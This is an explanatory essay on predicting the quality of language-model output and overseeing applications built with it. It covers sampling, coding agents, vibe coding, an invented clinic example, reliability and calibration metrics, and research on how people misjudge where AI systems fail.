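# Predicting the quality of AI output and overseeing the applications built with it

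## From a request to an application that others rely on

Predicting the quality of AI output means judging, before an AI system answers a request, whether the answer will be good enough for its purpose. People now ask these systems for reports, records and whole computer programs as well as advice, and they store the results, pass them on, or put them into use among people who had no part in the request. Oversight is the checking, correcting and stopping that people do once the output is in use. Both prediction and oversight depend on how these systems produce text, and on who comes between the company that trains a model and the person whose appointment or medical record depends on the result.

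### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, a step engineers call "sampling", then adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It produces letters, summaries and program code this way.

*Content generation parameters*, a page in Google Cloud's documentation for programmers, gives an example in which three tokens, A, B and C, have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A setting called top-P restricts the choice to the most likely tokens, counted from the top until their probabilities add up to a chosen value. If that value is 0.5, the model can choose A or B but not C. A is 1.5 times as likely as B, so out of a hundred identical requests, about sixty would continue with A and forty with B.

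Another setting, temperature, sharpens or flattens these odds. The model gives each token a raw score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. At T = 1, the split between A and B stays at 60 to 40. At T = 0.5 it becomes about 69 to 31, and at T = 2 about 55 to 45. As T approaches zero, the software picks the most likely token almost every time.

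The model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already picked. A different pick early on can therefore lead to a different sentence, and then a different document.

### Why the same request can give different results

Sampling is the most obvious reason outputs vary. Cohere's *Temperature*, a help page from a company that sells access to its models, says the same prompt may give different outputs each time. Results can vary even at a temperature of 0, according to Real Python, a programming tutorial site, so Cohere's page oversimplifies when it says that this setting always gives the same output.

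The remaining variation comes from the servers, as the AI research company Thinking Machines Lab found (quoted in Willison, 2025). A provider's servers process many people's requests together in batches, whose size varies with the load. Batch size can change the order in which a server adds up long rows of numbers. Because the server rounds as it goes, a different order can change the last digits of the sum. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one is chosen. The same request may therefore produce different output at a busy hour than at night, and the sender would have no way to discover why.

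Engineers can remove this variation if they accept slower answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the model-serving software SGLang with repeatable output and reports an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with the 61.5% that Thinking Machines Lab had reported for its own method.

Programmers who build on somebody else's model have less control over this. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error when a programmer sets the temperature to anything but its default. Cohere lets programmers fix the seed, the number from which the software derives its random picks, but warns that later updates to the model may undo the effect. So someone who tested a request in spring may be using a somewhat different model in autumn.

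This kind of variation isn't necessarily a fault, since two summaries of the same letter can differ in every sentence and both be right. A model can also produce the same wrong summary every time, so repeatable output isn't necessarily accurate.

### From answering to acting

A simple chatbot returns text and stops. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a database. A language model still produces the text, but ordinary software runs parts of that text as commands and adds the results to the model's next input.

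*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for writing software. The user states a goal in plain language. The agent software then assembles the model's input: the request, the earlier conversation, the relevant project files and sometimes notes from previous sessions. The model uses this input to generate a plan and the code. The agent software carries out the actions the output calls for, such as installing a package or querying a database, and then builds and tests the program. If a test fails, the error message goes back to the model for another attempt. At the end, the agent may also deploy the program to a server where other people can use it.

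It is easy to overlook how the text given to the model is assembled. Because a project and the conversation about it both grow, a user who types the same sentence on Monday and on Friday has probably given the model different text to work from.

Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy for coding agents, according to what the agent may do unasked and what a person must still approve. With autocompletion, a programmer accepts or rejects every suggested line. With guided generation, she decides which fragments to copy into her project, and with multi-file editing, she approves each set of changes. A tool-using agent runs commands while she supervises the session and approves the risky ones. An autonomous agent plans, writes, tests and submits the work, and she judges the finished result. A self-directed agent also starts maintenance tasks on its own, within policies that people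 have set. The levels describe a way of working, so the same agent may wait for approval of every change in one office and run unattended in another.

### Vibe coding

Vibe coding is building software by describing it to an AI in ordinary language and accepting the code with little or no reading. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former AI director at Tesla, coined the term in a post on X, according to Communications of the ACM. *Word* (O'Toole, 2025), a message to a mailing list on word histories, dates the post to 2 February 2025. Karpathy described programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back in without comment. When a bug persisted, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought the method "not too bad" for throwaway weekend projects.

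The meaning of "vibe coding" soon broadened. Jha and colleagues use it for any software development in which natural language is the main interface and AI systems do a growing share of the work, regardless of how much of it a human reviews. They cite Collins Dictionary's choice of the term as Word of the Year for 2025 as a sign of this wider use. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, prefers the original sense. He observes that many programmers now have a model write all their code but still review it and care about its structure, and he calls this "agentic programming". Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, similarly distinguish vibe coding from AI-assisted programming, in which developers remain responsible for the design and for reviewing the code.

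The dispute over the term "vibe coding" hardly matters for someone who cannot read code. She cannot review the code, so she has no choice but to vibe code in Karpathy's sense.

### How many people build this way

Lovable, a Swedish service on which people build applications by chatting with an AI, gives some idea of the scale of this practice. Tech.eu's *Lovable becomes fastest software company ever to reach $100M ARR* (2025) reports that the company announced in July 2025 that its product had become "fully agentic". According to Deng and colleagues, Lovable reportedly had more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026.

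These are the company's own figures, and the user count is slightly less certain than it looks. Deng and colleagues took the numbers from a page by Panto, a software vendor, which reported that Lovable was "nearing" eight million users in late 2025, based on a statement by Lovable's chief executive. Çıtak (2025) reports in *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after $200 million funding round* that he said this at a conference in Lisbon that November.

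The daily figure has a different weakness because its unit is so broad. Lovable (2025) counts "projects", which may be anything from a running business to an experiment dropped the same afternoon. The Mainstream (2026) gives about 200,000 a day, but that includes existing projects that were updated. The company's totals are at least consistent with each other. Lovable claimed 25 million projects in its first year and, in a later, undated announcement, more than 60 million since its launch in November 2024. The two counts are less than a year apart, which implies roughly 100,000 a day. As far as the published figures show, no outsider has confirmed any of this, and The Next Web describes the data in the company's June 2026 report as self-reported and unaudited.

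According to that report, Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), 80% of these people describe their roles as non-technical, and nearly two thirds come from outside the technology industry, from fields that include healthcare. They make internal tools, customer databases, inventory systems and online shops. Together, projects on the service receive an average of 720 million visits a month, so at least some of these applications serve many people besides their makers.

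### A clinic and its application

In an invented example, a small clinic receives about forty messages a day from patients through its website, and sorting them takes up the receptionist's morning. The clinic's manager, who cannot program, asks a service like Lovable for an application that summarises each message for the doctor and books the patient an appointment. Within the hour she has one that works. She tries it on five messages she made up, finds the summaries good, and starts using it.

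The application depends on language models in two ways. An agent wrote its code, which stays the same until somebody asks for a change. The application also sends each patient's message to a language model, which generates a new summary by sampling. The manager has seen five of these summaries, and the application will produce forty a day. She may later ask for a small change to the code, such as a different colour for urgent messages, and Fowler warns that such a request can introduce errors into parts of a program that should not have changed.

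The model developer is the company that trains the AI model on which the platform or agent runs. It knows how it trained the model and how the model did in the tests it ran, but it doesn't know the clinic's routines or which messages should worry a doctor there.

The platform is the service, such as Lovable or Replit, that a builder uses to make and host an application. Lovable supplies hosting, databases, logins and payments, so the account includes much of what the manager would once have needed a technician to set up. It also uses several models and assigns each part of the work to one of them, so a builder may not know whose model wrote which part. A platform can scan the code for security defects, but no one can tell from the code whether a summary accurately conveys a patient's message.

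The builder is the person who has an AI make an application and then puts it to use, whether or not they can program. Here the builder is the manager, who knows how the clinic works and what the application shows on the screen. She could open the code, but she wouldn't understand it.

Other people's data or decisions also depend on the application. The doctor sees the summary, but she sees the original message only if the application displays it or she looks for it. The patient learns the appointment time. Neither of them necessarily knows that a language model was involved.

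The manager could only use her five trials to predict how good the summaries would be, and she had written those messages herself, in tidy sentences with one complaint each. Real patients misspell the names of their medicines, write in a second language, and mention the most important thing last. Perhaps a person in her place can foresee how well the application will handle such messages. If not, a test or another model might be able to predict it.

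A mistake in a summary can affect the later steps that rely on it. Suppose a patient writes that she needs more blood pressure tablets and that her chest has felt tight on the stairs since Sunday. The summary mentions the tablets but omits the chest tightness, so the application books a routine appointment in two weeks. The doctor reads the summary and renews the prescription. The summary then goes into the patient's file, where a colleague later takes it for a full account of what she reported. The doctor might catch the omission by opening the original message, or the patient might phone to ask why she has to wait so long, but it is also possible that nobody notices.

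It is not obvious who must check the application's output. The doctor could read every message in full, but then the application would save her little time. The manager could compare some of the summaries with the originals, although she is not a clinician. The platform and the model developer can test their own products, but they don't know the patient. Deng and colleagues observe that many AI agents leave security review, deployment and maintenance to the user, who in this case is the manager. The answer also depends on whether "must" refers to what the law requires, which has its own names for these parties, or to a fair division of the work, since the law and fairness may assign the checking to different people.

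## What it means for output quality to be predictable

The clinic's manager found five summaries good and inferred that the rest would be too. How sound that inference was depends on how predictable the output is. Predictability means how well a given party can tell whether the output for a given request will be good enough. It varies with both the party and the request, so the model developer may foresee a failure that the manager cannot, and the manager may foresee a failure for one patient's message but not for the next.

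### Forecasting the quality, not the words

Nobody can predict exactly which words a language model will produce, but most purposes don't require it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper proposing a research field of that name, separates an AI system's own task from the task of forecasting whether the system will succeed at it. In one of its examples, a company asks a language model for a marketing speech. The company hopes for original, even surprising, content, but it still wants to know whether the speech will follow the outline, contain nothing offensive and persuade people to buy the product.

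The paper measures unpredictability as the smallest average error that any forecaster in a chosen group can achieve. In its simplest form:

unpredictability = min over f in F of the average of S( f(i, s, u), v )

Here i is the request, s the system, u the user, and v a measure of how good the outcome was. A forecaster f gives probabilities for v, and S is a penalty that grows as the forecast departs from what happened. F is the set of forecasters available on a given budget of data, time and computing power. A forecaster with a larger budget may find a pattern that one with a smaller budget misses, so unpredictability depends on the forecaster and the budget.

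The paper illustrates how predictability differs from accuracy with six imaginary self-driving cars, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. The first car's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a passenger with a map can decide before a trip whether to use it. The performance of the last two cars has no simple relation to bends or fog, so their passengers can't tell beforehand how well the car will drive.

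Under the formula, a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore weighs predictability against performance, and looks for conditions in which both a system is likely to do well and forecasts of its success are accurate.

Forecasting also requires deciding what counts as a failure. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence, which may no longer hold after the system changes. The manager had some evidence, but she had never decided whether a summary that reports a patient's main request and leaves out a second complaint counts as a failure.

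### Two assistants with the same accuracy

Suppose two assistants each get an average of 90 out of 100 tasks right. Assistant A always fails the ten tasks that involve converting dates and never fails the others. Assistant B has a 0.1 probability of failing each task.

Accuracy cannot tell A and B apart, but consistency can. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run each task several times and take p, the share of runs that succeed. Over N tasks they define:

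outcome consistency = (1/N) Σ (2p − 1)²

The squared term is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for a task that succeeds half the time. For A, p is 1 on ninety tasks and 0 on ten, so every term is 1 and the average is 1. For B, the true success rate is 0.9 on every task, which gives (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues run each task only five times. B would then score about 0.71 on average, because many tasks would succeed all five times by luck.

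A user who knows A's pattern can avoid all of its errors by converting the dates herself, but she can't work around B's errors because they follow no pattern.

However, A's consistency helps only someone who can recognise the tasks on which it fails. If those ten tasks had nothing visible in common, A would still score 1, but a user could not tell whether it would fail on a new task. A short trial may not reveal the failures either, because at a failure rate of 10%, five randomly chosen tasks all succeed about 59% of the time. If none of the manager's five invented messages contained a date, A would have passed her trial every time, and it would also have passed a trial of five hundred such messages.

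Robustness is how well an AI system maintains its quality when the wording, format or working conditions change but the task stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by dividing the accuracy under changed conditions by the original accuracy and capping the result at 1. They do this for reworded instructions, rearranged data and failing tools. If an assistant gets 90 tasks right in the original wording and 81 after rewording, its robustness to wording is 0.9.

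This ratio compares totals, so it can hide changes that matter for prediction. If rewording breaks five tasks and repairs five others, the ratio stays at 1, but a user who had memorised which tasks work would now be wrong about ten of them. A system that isn't robust can still be predictable. For example, if a car fails only in fog, people can predict when it will fail.

### What stated confidence adds

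An assistant can also report how confident it is, as a number c between 0 and 1. Calibration is the agreement between these numbers and the share of answers that prove correct. To compute the error, one sorts the tasks into groups with similar confidence and takes the gap in each group between average confidence c̄ and the share correct ȳ. One then averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of tasks n in its group:

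calibration error = Σ (n/N) |ȳ − c̄|

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct outputs from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Among all possible pairs of one correct and one wrong output, it is the share in which the correct output had the higher confidence. A tie counts as half, so uninformative confidence scores give an AUROC of 0.5.

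The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. The error is the average of (c − y)², where c is the predicted probability that an output is correct, and y is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues subtract this error from 1, and do the same with the calibration error, so that higher is better.

If B reports 90% confidence every time, all its tasks fall into one group, in which confidence and accuracy are both 0.9, so it is perfectly calibrated. Every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5 under the usual rule for ties. Rabanser and colleagues' printed formula counts only strict wins and would give 0. The Brier error is (90 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9²) / 100 = 0.09, which makes the score 0.91.

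The table compares B with three versions of A that differ only in the confidence they report.

| Assistant and reported confidence | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration (1 − error) | AUROC | Brier (1 − error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, always 90% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| A, always 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| A, 0% on date tasks, 100% on the rest | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
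| A, 50% on date tasks, 60% on the rest | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.0 | 0.83 |

In the first two rows, the confidence measures are identical, although A's errors are avoidable and B's are not. In the last row, the numbers are far too low for the tasks A gets right, but they are more useful than B's constant 90%. A user who redoes everything marked 50% avoids every error, but she can't use a constant 90% to decide which answers to check.

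The Brier score still ranks B above this last version of A. This matters because Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score alone as their overall measure of predictability. They also present their measures as independent of accuracy, but the Brier score is not quite independent of it. An assistant that always reports its own accuracy a as its confidence scores 1 − a(1 − a), which is 0.91 if it is right 90% of the time and 0.75 if it is right half the time. In both cases, its confidence gives no hint of which outputs are wrong. It is safer to read calibration and AUROC separately, especially since the same researchers found that recent models had improved more clearly in calibration than in discrimination.

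### Predictable to whom

A forecaster who knows only that A is right 90% of the time will predict 90% for every task and have an average Brier error of 0.09. A forecaster who also knows about the dates will have an error of 0. For B, no forecaster can achieve an average error below 0.09, however much data she collects. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes this point with a biased coin. Someone who knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time still has an average error of 0.21.

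Psychologists distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more observation could remove, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing itself. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) applies this distinction to how people experience software. It also distinguishes how well people can predict a system from how well they feel they can, and its experiment supports separating the two. Adding randomness to a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative made people's predictions worse but did not change how predictable they felt the program was.

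Besides the user, the forecaster can be the AI system itself, through the confidence it reports, or an assessor, a separate model trained to forecast whether an AI system will succeed on a particular task. Rabanser and colleagues use the word "predictability" only for the system's own confidence. This is narrower than the definition here, and a system could do well on it while its users still cannot predict the quality of its output. If the clinic's application never displays a confidence figure, for instance, a well-calibrated model does not help the manager.

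Someone who finds a pattern in a system's failures can share it with others. An outside tester who tries thousands of messages might discover that A fails on dates and tell the manager, who can then predict A's failures too. The tester could report only a failure rate for B.

That rate is still useful to the manager. B will nearly always get between 84 and 96 out of 100 tasks right, which is precise enough to estimate how many corrections to expect in a week. The rate doesn't help the doctor, who has one patient's summary in front of her.

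### Before the output exists, or after reading it

People can forecast quality before they send a request, or judge it after the output exists but before anyone acts on it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls the first kind of forecaster "anticipative" and the second "reactive". Only an anticipative forecast can help the manager decide whether to use the application, or which messages to keep out of it. In their tests, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after it had finished the task, so those ratings are reactive. An agent that books appointments may already have booked one by the time it gives such a rating.

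Judging an output afterwards is usually easier than predicting its quality, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes, but that depends on what the judge can see. In the paper's notation, a reactive forecaster has the output o as well as the request i. The doctor who reads only the summary has o without i. A summary that leaves out the tightness in a patient's chest reads just as well as a complete one, so she has no reason to doubt it from the output alone.

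Repeating a request can also reveal errors. Suppose a user runs every task through B twice, each task has one right answer, and failures in the two runs are independent. Both runs will be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, and in the other 18% one will be right and one wrong. If she accepts an answer only when the two runs agree, at most about 1 in 80 accepted answers will be wrong, compared with 1 in 10 from a single run. This check is useless with A, because A gets the same dates wrong both times. So although nobody can predict B's errors in advance, B's answers are easier to check afterwards than A's for someone who is willing to pay for each task twice and doesn't know A's weakness.

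A system may also withhold an answer. Pan and colleagues consider a system's behaviour reliable when it detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. If A did this on the ten date tasks, it would still complete only 90 of the 100 tasks, but none of its users would receive a wrong answer.

### Requests with no single right answer

Converting a date has one right result, while a cover letter can be good in many ways, and whether it is good enough depends partly on the person who asked for it. The formula for unpredictability allows for this by including the user, u. However, it is often unclear from the request what the user wants.

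Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, tried to measure how much it leaves out. They selected 12,000 of 4.8 million real conversations between people and AI systems, choosing ones in which the user had sent follow-up messages and excluding programming and mathematics, where correctness is usually well defined. A language model then read each user's follow-ups and listed the expectations they expressed, an average of 2.91 per conversation.

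In one conversation, the user provided a CV and a job advertisement and asked for a cover letter. In follow-up messages, the user asked for three paragraphs, a less grandiose tone, some humour, and a mention of their recent return to America from China.

The researchers then gave six models only the first message and had them predict what the user would expect. They counted an expectation as covered if another language model judged that one of the predictions closely matched its meaning. Even with ten predictions per request, the strongest model covered only about 40% of the expectations.

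This study is relevant to the manager's problem, even though it tests whether models can predict people and she has to predict a model. In both cases, a forecaster who has only the request lacks much of what will determine the user's verdict.

The figure of 40% needs some caution, however, because the expectations come from follow-up messages and so are mostly things that the first reply missed. The data leave out expectations that the first reply met and users who were satisfied at once, which probably makes expectations look harder to guess than they are. The six models were GPT-4o and five with only 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All six are weak by the standards of 2026, so newer models might cover more.

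The users also may not have had these expectations when they wrote their first message. The user who wanted a cover letter asked for more personality and fun, then complained that the next draft was "a bit too excited". Li and colleagues describe this user as having the requirements in mind from the beginning, but it seems more likely that the user worked out some of them by reading drafts. In that case, not even the user could have fully predicted their verdict.

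The definition of predictability still applies, but more clearly to some aspects of quality than to others. A reader can check whether a cover letter invents an employer or runs to three pages without knowing the applicant's taste in jokes. If a patient reports tightness in her chest, every good summary of her message will mention it, however much the summaries differ otherwise. Forecasting whether an output will meet such minimum requirements is a well-defined task even when forecasting whether someone will like it is not.

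### When people want variation

Some users don't want AI systems to be too predictable. One person Schuff and colleagues interviewed said "AI needs to be just unpredictable enough and in the right way". Rabanser and colleagues address a similar objection to their own measures. They concede that a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time would be consistent but of little use, so people who build such tools may give consistency less weight or leave it out.

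They concede more than they need to. Their formula for outcome consistency measures only whether each run succeeds, so a tool that offers different ideas every time scores 1 if all of them are usable. A writer who welcomes surprising content can still want to know that it will be worth reading. The objection does apply to another of their measures, which compares an agent's actions across runs, and they suggest leaving that measure out for creative work.

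The rest of the objection concerns people who don't mind failures because they pick the best of many attempts. Suppose each slogan from a model has a 30% chance of being usable, independently of the others. Nobody can predict which slogans will be usable, but a batch of ten will contain at least one 97% of the time. The user can rely on the batch if she reads all ten and can recognise a usable slogan. The clinic's application, however, gives the doctor only one summary per message, so she has nothing to choose from.

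## How well people foresee where AI will fail

The clinic's manager judged her application by five summaries, much as an employer judges a candidate by a trial day. According to one argument, this is a mistake, because people infer what an AI system can do from the little they have seen it do, as they would with a person. The inference usually works with a person because human abilities are correlated, and someone who can do a hard sum can do an easy one. The abilities of AI systems are correlated differently, so people will rely on these systems where they fail and may avoid them where they would succeed.

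### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and gave a new estimate for the first. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections, ranging from law and mathematics to puzzles meant to be hard for language models. The survey produced 18,972 pairs of estimates.

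For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of these as the survey went on. On 492 new pairs, BERT separated those that changed most people's estimates from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. A forecast based only on whether the model had answered the other question correctly reached 0.60. People's inferences are therefore regular enough for a program to learn.

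People's inferences about a model also look like the ones they would make about a person. BERT predicts that a wrong answer in chemistry is very likely to change people's expectations for a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't change their expectations for arithmetic. People infer little about a difficult chemistry question from a right answer to a basic question about colour, but a wrong answer makes them doubt that the model can manage it. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, the average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

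However, nobody in the survey judged a human, so the resemblance is an impression from examples. Participants also judged an unnamed model by a single answer. Someone who has used an assistant daily for a year may have learned to judge it differently, and Vafa and colleagues expect people's inferences to change with experience.

### Why the inference works for people

The claim that human abilities are correlated comes from everyday experience and from psychology. For more than a century, psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The correlations are far from perfect, and an excellent surgeon may write poorly.

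Difficulty within a single skill is a better guide. A person who can add fifty-digit numbers will get four-digit ones right unless she is careless. People also tend not to answer questions that are beyond them, as Lexin Zhou remarks in *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a Universitat Politècnica de València press release about a study he led. An employer who has seen a candidate do something hard can therefore trust him with the easy work and expect him to say when a task is too difficult for him.

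### Hard tasks solved and easy ones failed

That study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), tested whether language models offer the same two assurances. It covered 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, which was built by an open scientific collaboration. The tasks were additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and changes to a text, such as shortening the talks in a conference programme. The researchers rated each task's difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of ordinary people they expected to fail it, and gave the models the tasks in 15 natural wordings.

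Almost all the models did worse on tasks that people find harder, so how hard people find a task is a useful guide to whether AI will fail at it. But the researchers found almost no level of difficulty at which the models made no errors. Even at the easiest level, every LLaMA model got fewer than 60% of the answers right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on tasks of medium and high difficulty, and came close to perfect only on easy science questions.

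A user who has watched a model add fifty-digit numbers may still see it fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and then succeed at "3913 + 92 =". Vafa and colleagues found similar cases in the largest Llama 2 model, which correctly tracked players who swapped positions in a football team, then failed on a question with nearly the same wording.

Unlike people, the models also didn't avoid more questions as the difficulty rose, according to the Universitat Politècnica de València. Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as avoidant if the model declined to answer or gave an irrelevant reply. Early models often did this, while later ones far more often gave a plausible wrong answer.

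### Newer models

The newest model in that study dates from 2023. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later published a collection of examples from four models released in 2024. One of these models, OpenAI's o1-preview, correctly unscrambled a nineteen-letter word as "electroluminescence", but answered "mummy" for "myyum" when the answer was "yummy". The researchers call these examples anecdotal. The press release presents them as a finding that the problem persists, which is fair, but hand-picked examples can't show whether it has become rarer.

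More recent results are mixed. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) reports that current models answered nearly all of its multiple-choice questions correctly. Their errors clustered in questions that require combining probabilities and in areas where scientific knowledge is still changing. On the hardest questions, models from different families gave the same wrong answers. A genetic counsellor could learn to be careful with questions like these. But the study did not test whether anyone could foresee the errors, and it warns against equating its results with clinical reliability.

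*Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested twelve models three times each on automating part of the work of medical assessment, with less encouraging results. Several models made no errors when they completed the task but failed to complete it on at least one run. Someone who saw only a successful run would have ranked such a model among the best. The original argument is about inferring performance on one task from performance on another, but here even success on a task did not guarantee success when the same model repeated it.

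### When a better model misleads its users

If people misjudge where a model will fail, they may get worse results from a more capable one. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic, which it always gets right. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has the same number of questions in each of these three areas. She realises that the weaker model can do only arithmetic, so she gives it only those questions and gets no wrong answers. She concludes that the stronger model can do all mathematics, so she gives it every question, and a third of its answers are wrong.

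She also gets twice as many right answers from the stronger model. She is worse off with it only if a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps her.

To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched what eight models could do. For each question, the score is:

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here b is the probability people give, after seeing one other answer, that the model will be right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weight α is how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. A user with α = 1 relies on the model when she thinks it more likely right than wrong, and one with α = 99 wants to be 99% sure first. The researchers divided each model's total by the highest total it could have reached, so a perfect match scores 1.

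| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that, when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them.

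The conclusion is stronger than this evidence supports. At 99%, the best and worst models' scores differ by only 0.013. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and b is BERT's estimate of what people would believe, not what anyone reported. At α = 99, the score also depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt answers that were wrong. GPT-4's 0.379 therefore means that people would have given its wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, and Alpaca's about the same. Since each model's score is relative to its own maximum, making fewer errors does not raise GPT-4's score. The scores do suggest that people would be no more suspicious of a strong model's wrong answers than of a weak one's.

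*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) summarises a 2023 experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar. The consultants would presumably have ignored the AI's help where it did harm if they had been able to tell which tasks those were.

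### Judging an answer after reading it

Failing to foresee an error would matter less if people could recognise it in the finished answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The participants' estimates separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59 for GPT-3.5, 0.60 for Google's PaLM 2 and 0.59 for a version of GPT-4o. The models' confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities and did not show to participants, did so with AUROCs of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78.

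The comparison may slightly favor the models. The researchers chose questions from across the whole range of model confidence, and a measure separates cases more easily when its values are spread out. The participants also weren't experts, and a physicist would probably do better at judging an answer about colliding carts. When participants overruled the model in the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

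In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations. Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong. Their confidence fell when an explanation began with a phrase such as "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Participants' own answers to the questions were no more accurate, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one.

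Zhou and colleagues also had people check the models' answers. People often accepted wrong answers to difficult questions, even though they could reply that they were unsure. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Plausibility as Failure*. Their evaluators rated answers from several models over three rounds and relied more on fluency and structure as the tasks became denser. But the researchers also changed the rating forms between rounds, so the denser tasks may not be the only cause.

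### Why good averages leave surprising failures

Gans, an economist, has built a mathematical model of why an AI system can be good on average and still disappoint its users. He introduces it with a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long, and the longer spans sag more. The spans average 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span beneath her averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The pylons represent tasks that the AI system can do correctly, and the spans represent the gaps between them, where its answers are estimated from the nearest of those tasks.

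In the full model, tasks lie along a line. The known points are scattered at random, with an average of λ per unit of length. The correct answer varies along the line like a random walk, so nearby tasks have similar answers and distant ones may not. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, the system's expected squared error is:

error = d(X − d)/X

The error is zero at a known point, largest in the middle of a gap, and averages X/6 over a gap of length X. The average gap is 1/λ long, but a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall into a long gap than a short one, and the gap around it is 2/λ long on average. Users therefore meet an average error of 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) for a gap of average length.

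Gans then works out when a user should rely on the system. She gains 1 − error/q from using it on a task, where q is the error she can tolerate, and 0 from doing the task some other way. If she can't tell where the gaps are, she should use the system only if q is at least 1/(3λ). When q is exactly 1/(3λ), she gains nothing on average. If she could see the error for each task beforehand, she could use the system only where she would gain from it. By Gans's formulas, at the same q, she would then use it for about 62% of her tasks, and her average gain over all of them would be about a third of what perfect answers would bring. The system is equally good in both cases, so the gain comes entirely from knowing where to use it.

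Gans treats a larger or better-trained AI system as one with more known points. Doubling the number of points halves the average error but doesn't make the gaps more even. If the engineer doubles the number of pylons, the spans become 1 and 4 metres long, and the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the long ones. So average scores can keep rising while most of the remaining error stays in the long gaps. A developer would help users more by filling the longest gaps first than by adding points at random.

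Gans doesn't fit this theory to data. The doubling of the error also depends on users' tasks being spread evenly along the line. In practice, people often ask about subjects that are common in the training data, so many users may meet fewer long gaps than the model implies. The clinic might meet more, because its patients misspell medicines and write in a second language.

### Finding the reliable regions

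A user can learn where a system works by checking its answers. In Gans's model, the user assumes that the system makes similar errors on similar tasks, so when she checks one answer she also learns something about related tasks. She always checks where she is least certain. How fast she learns depends on how many ways her tasks differ, for example in language, length and subject.

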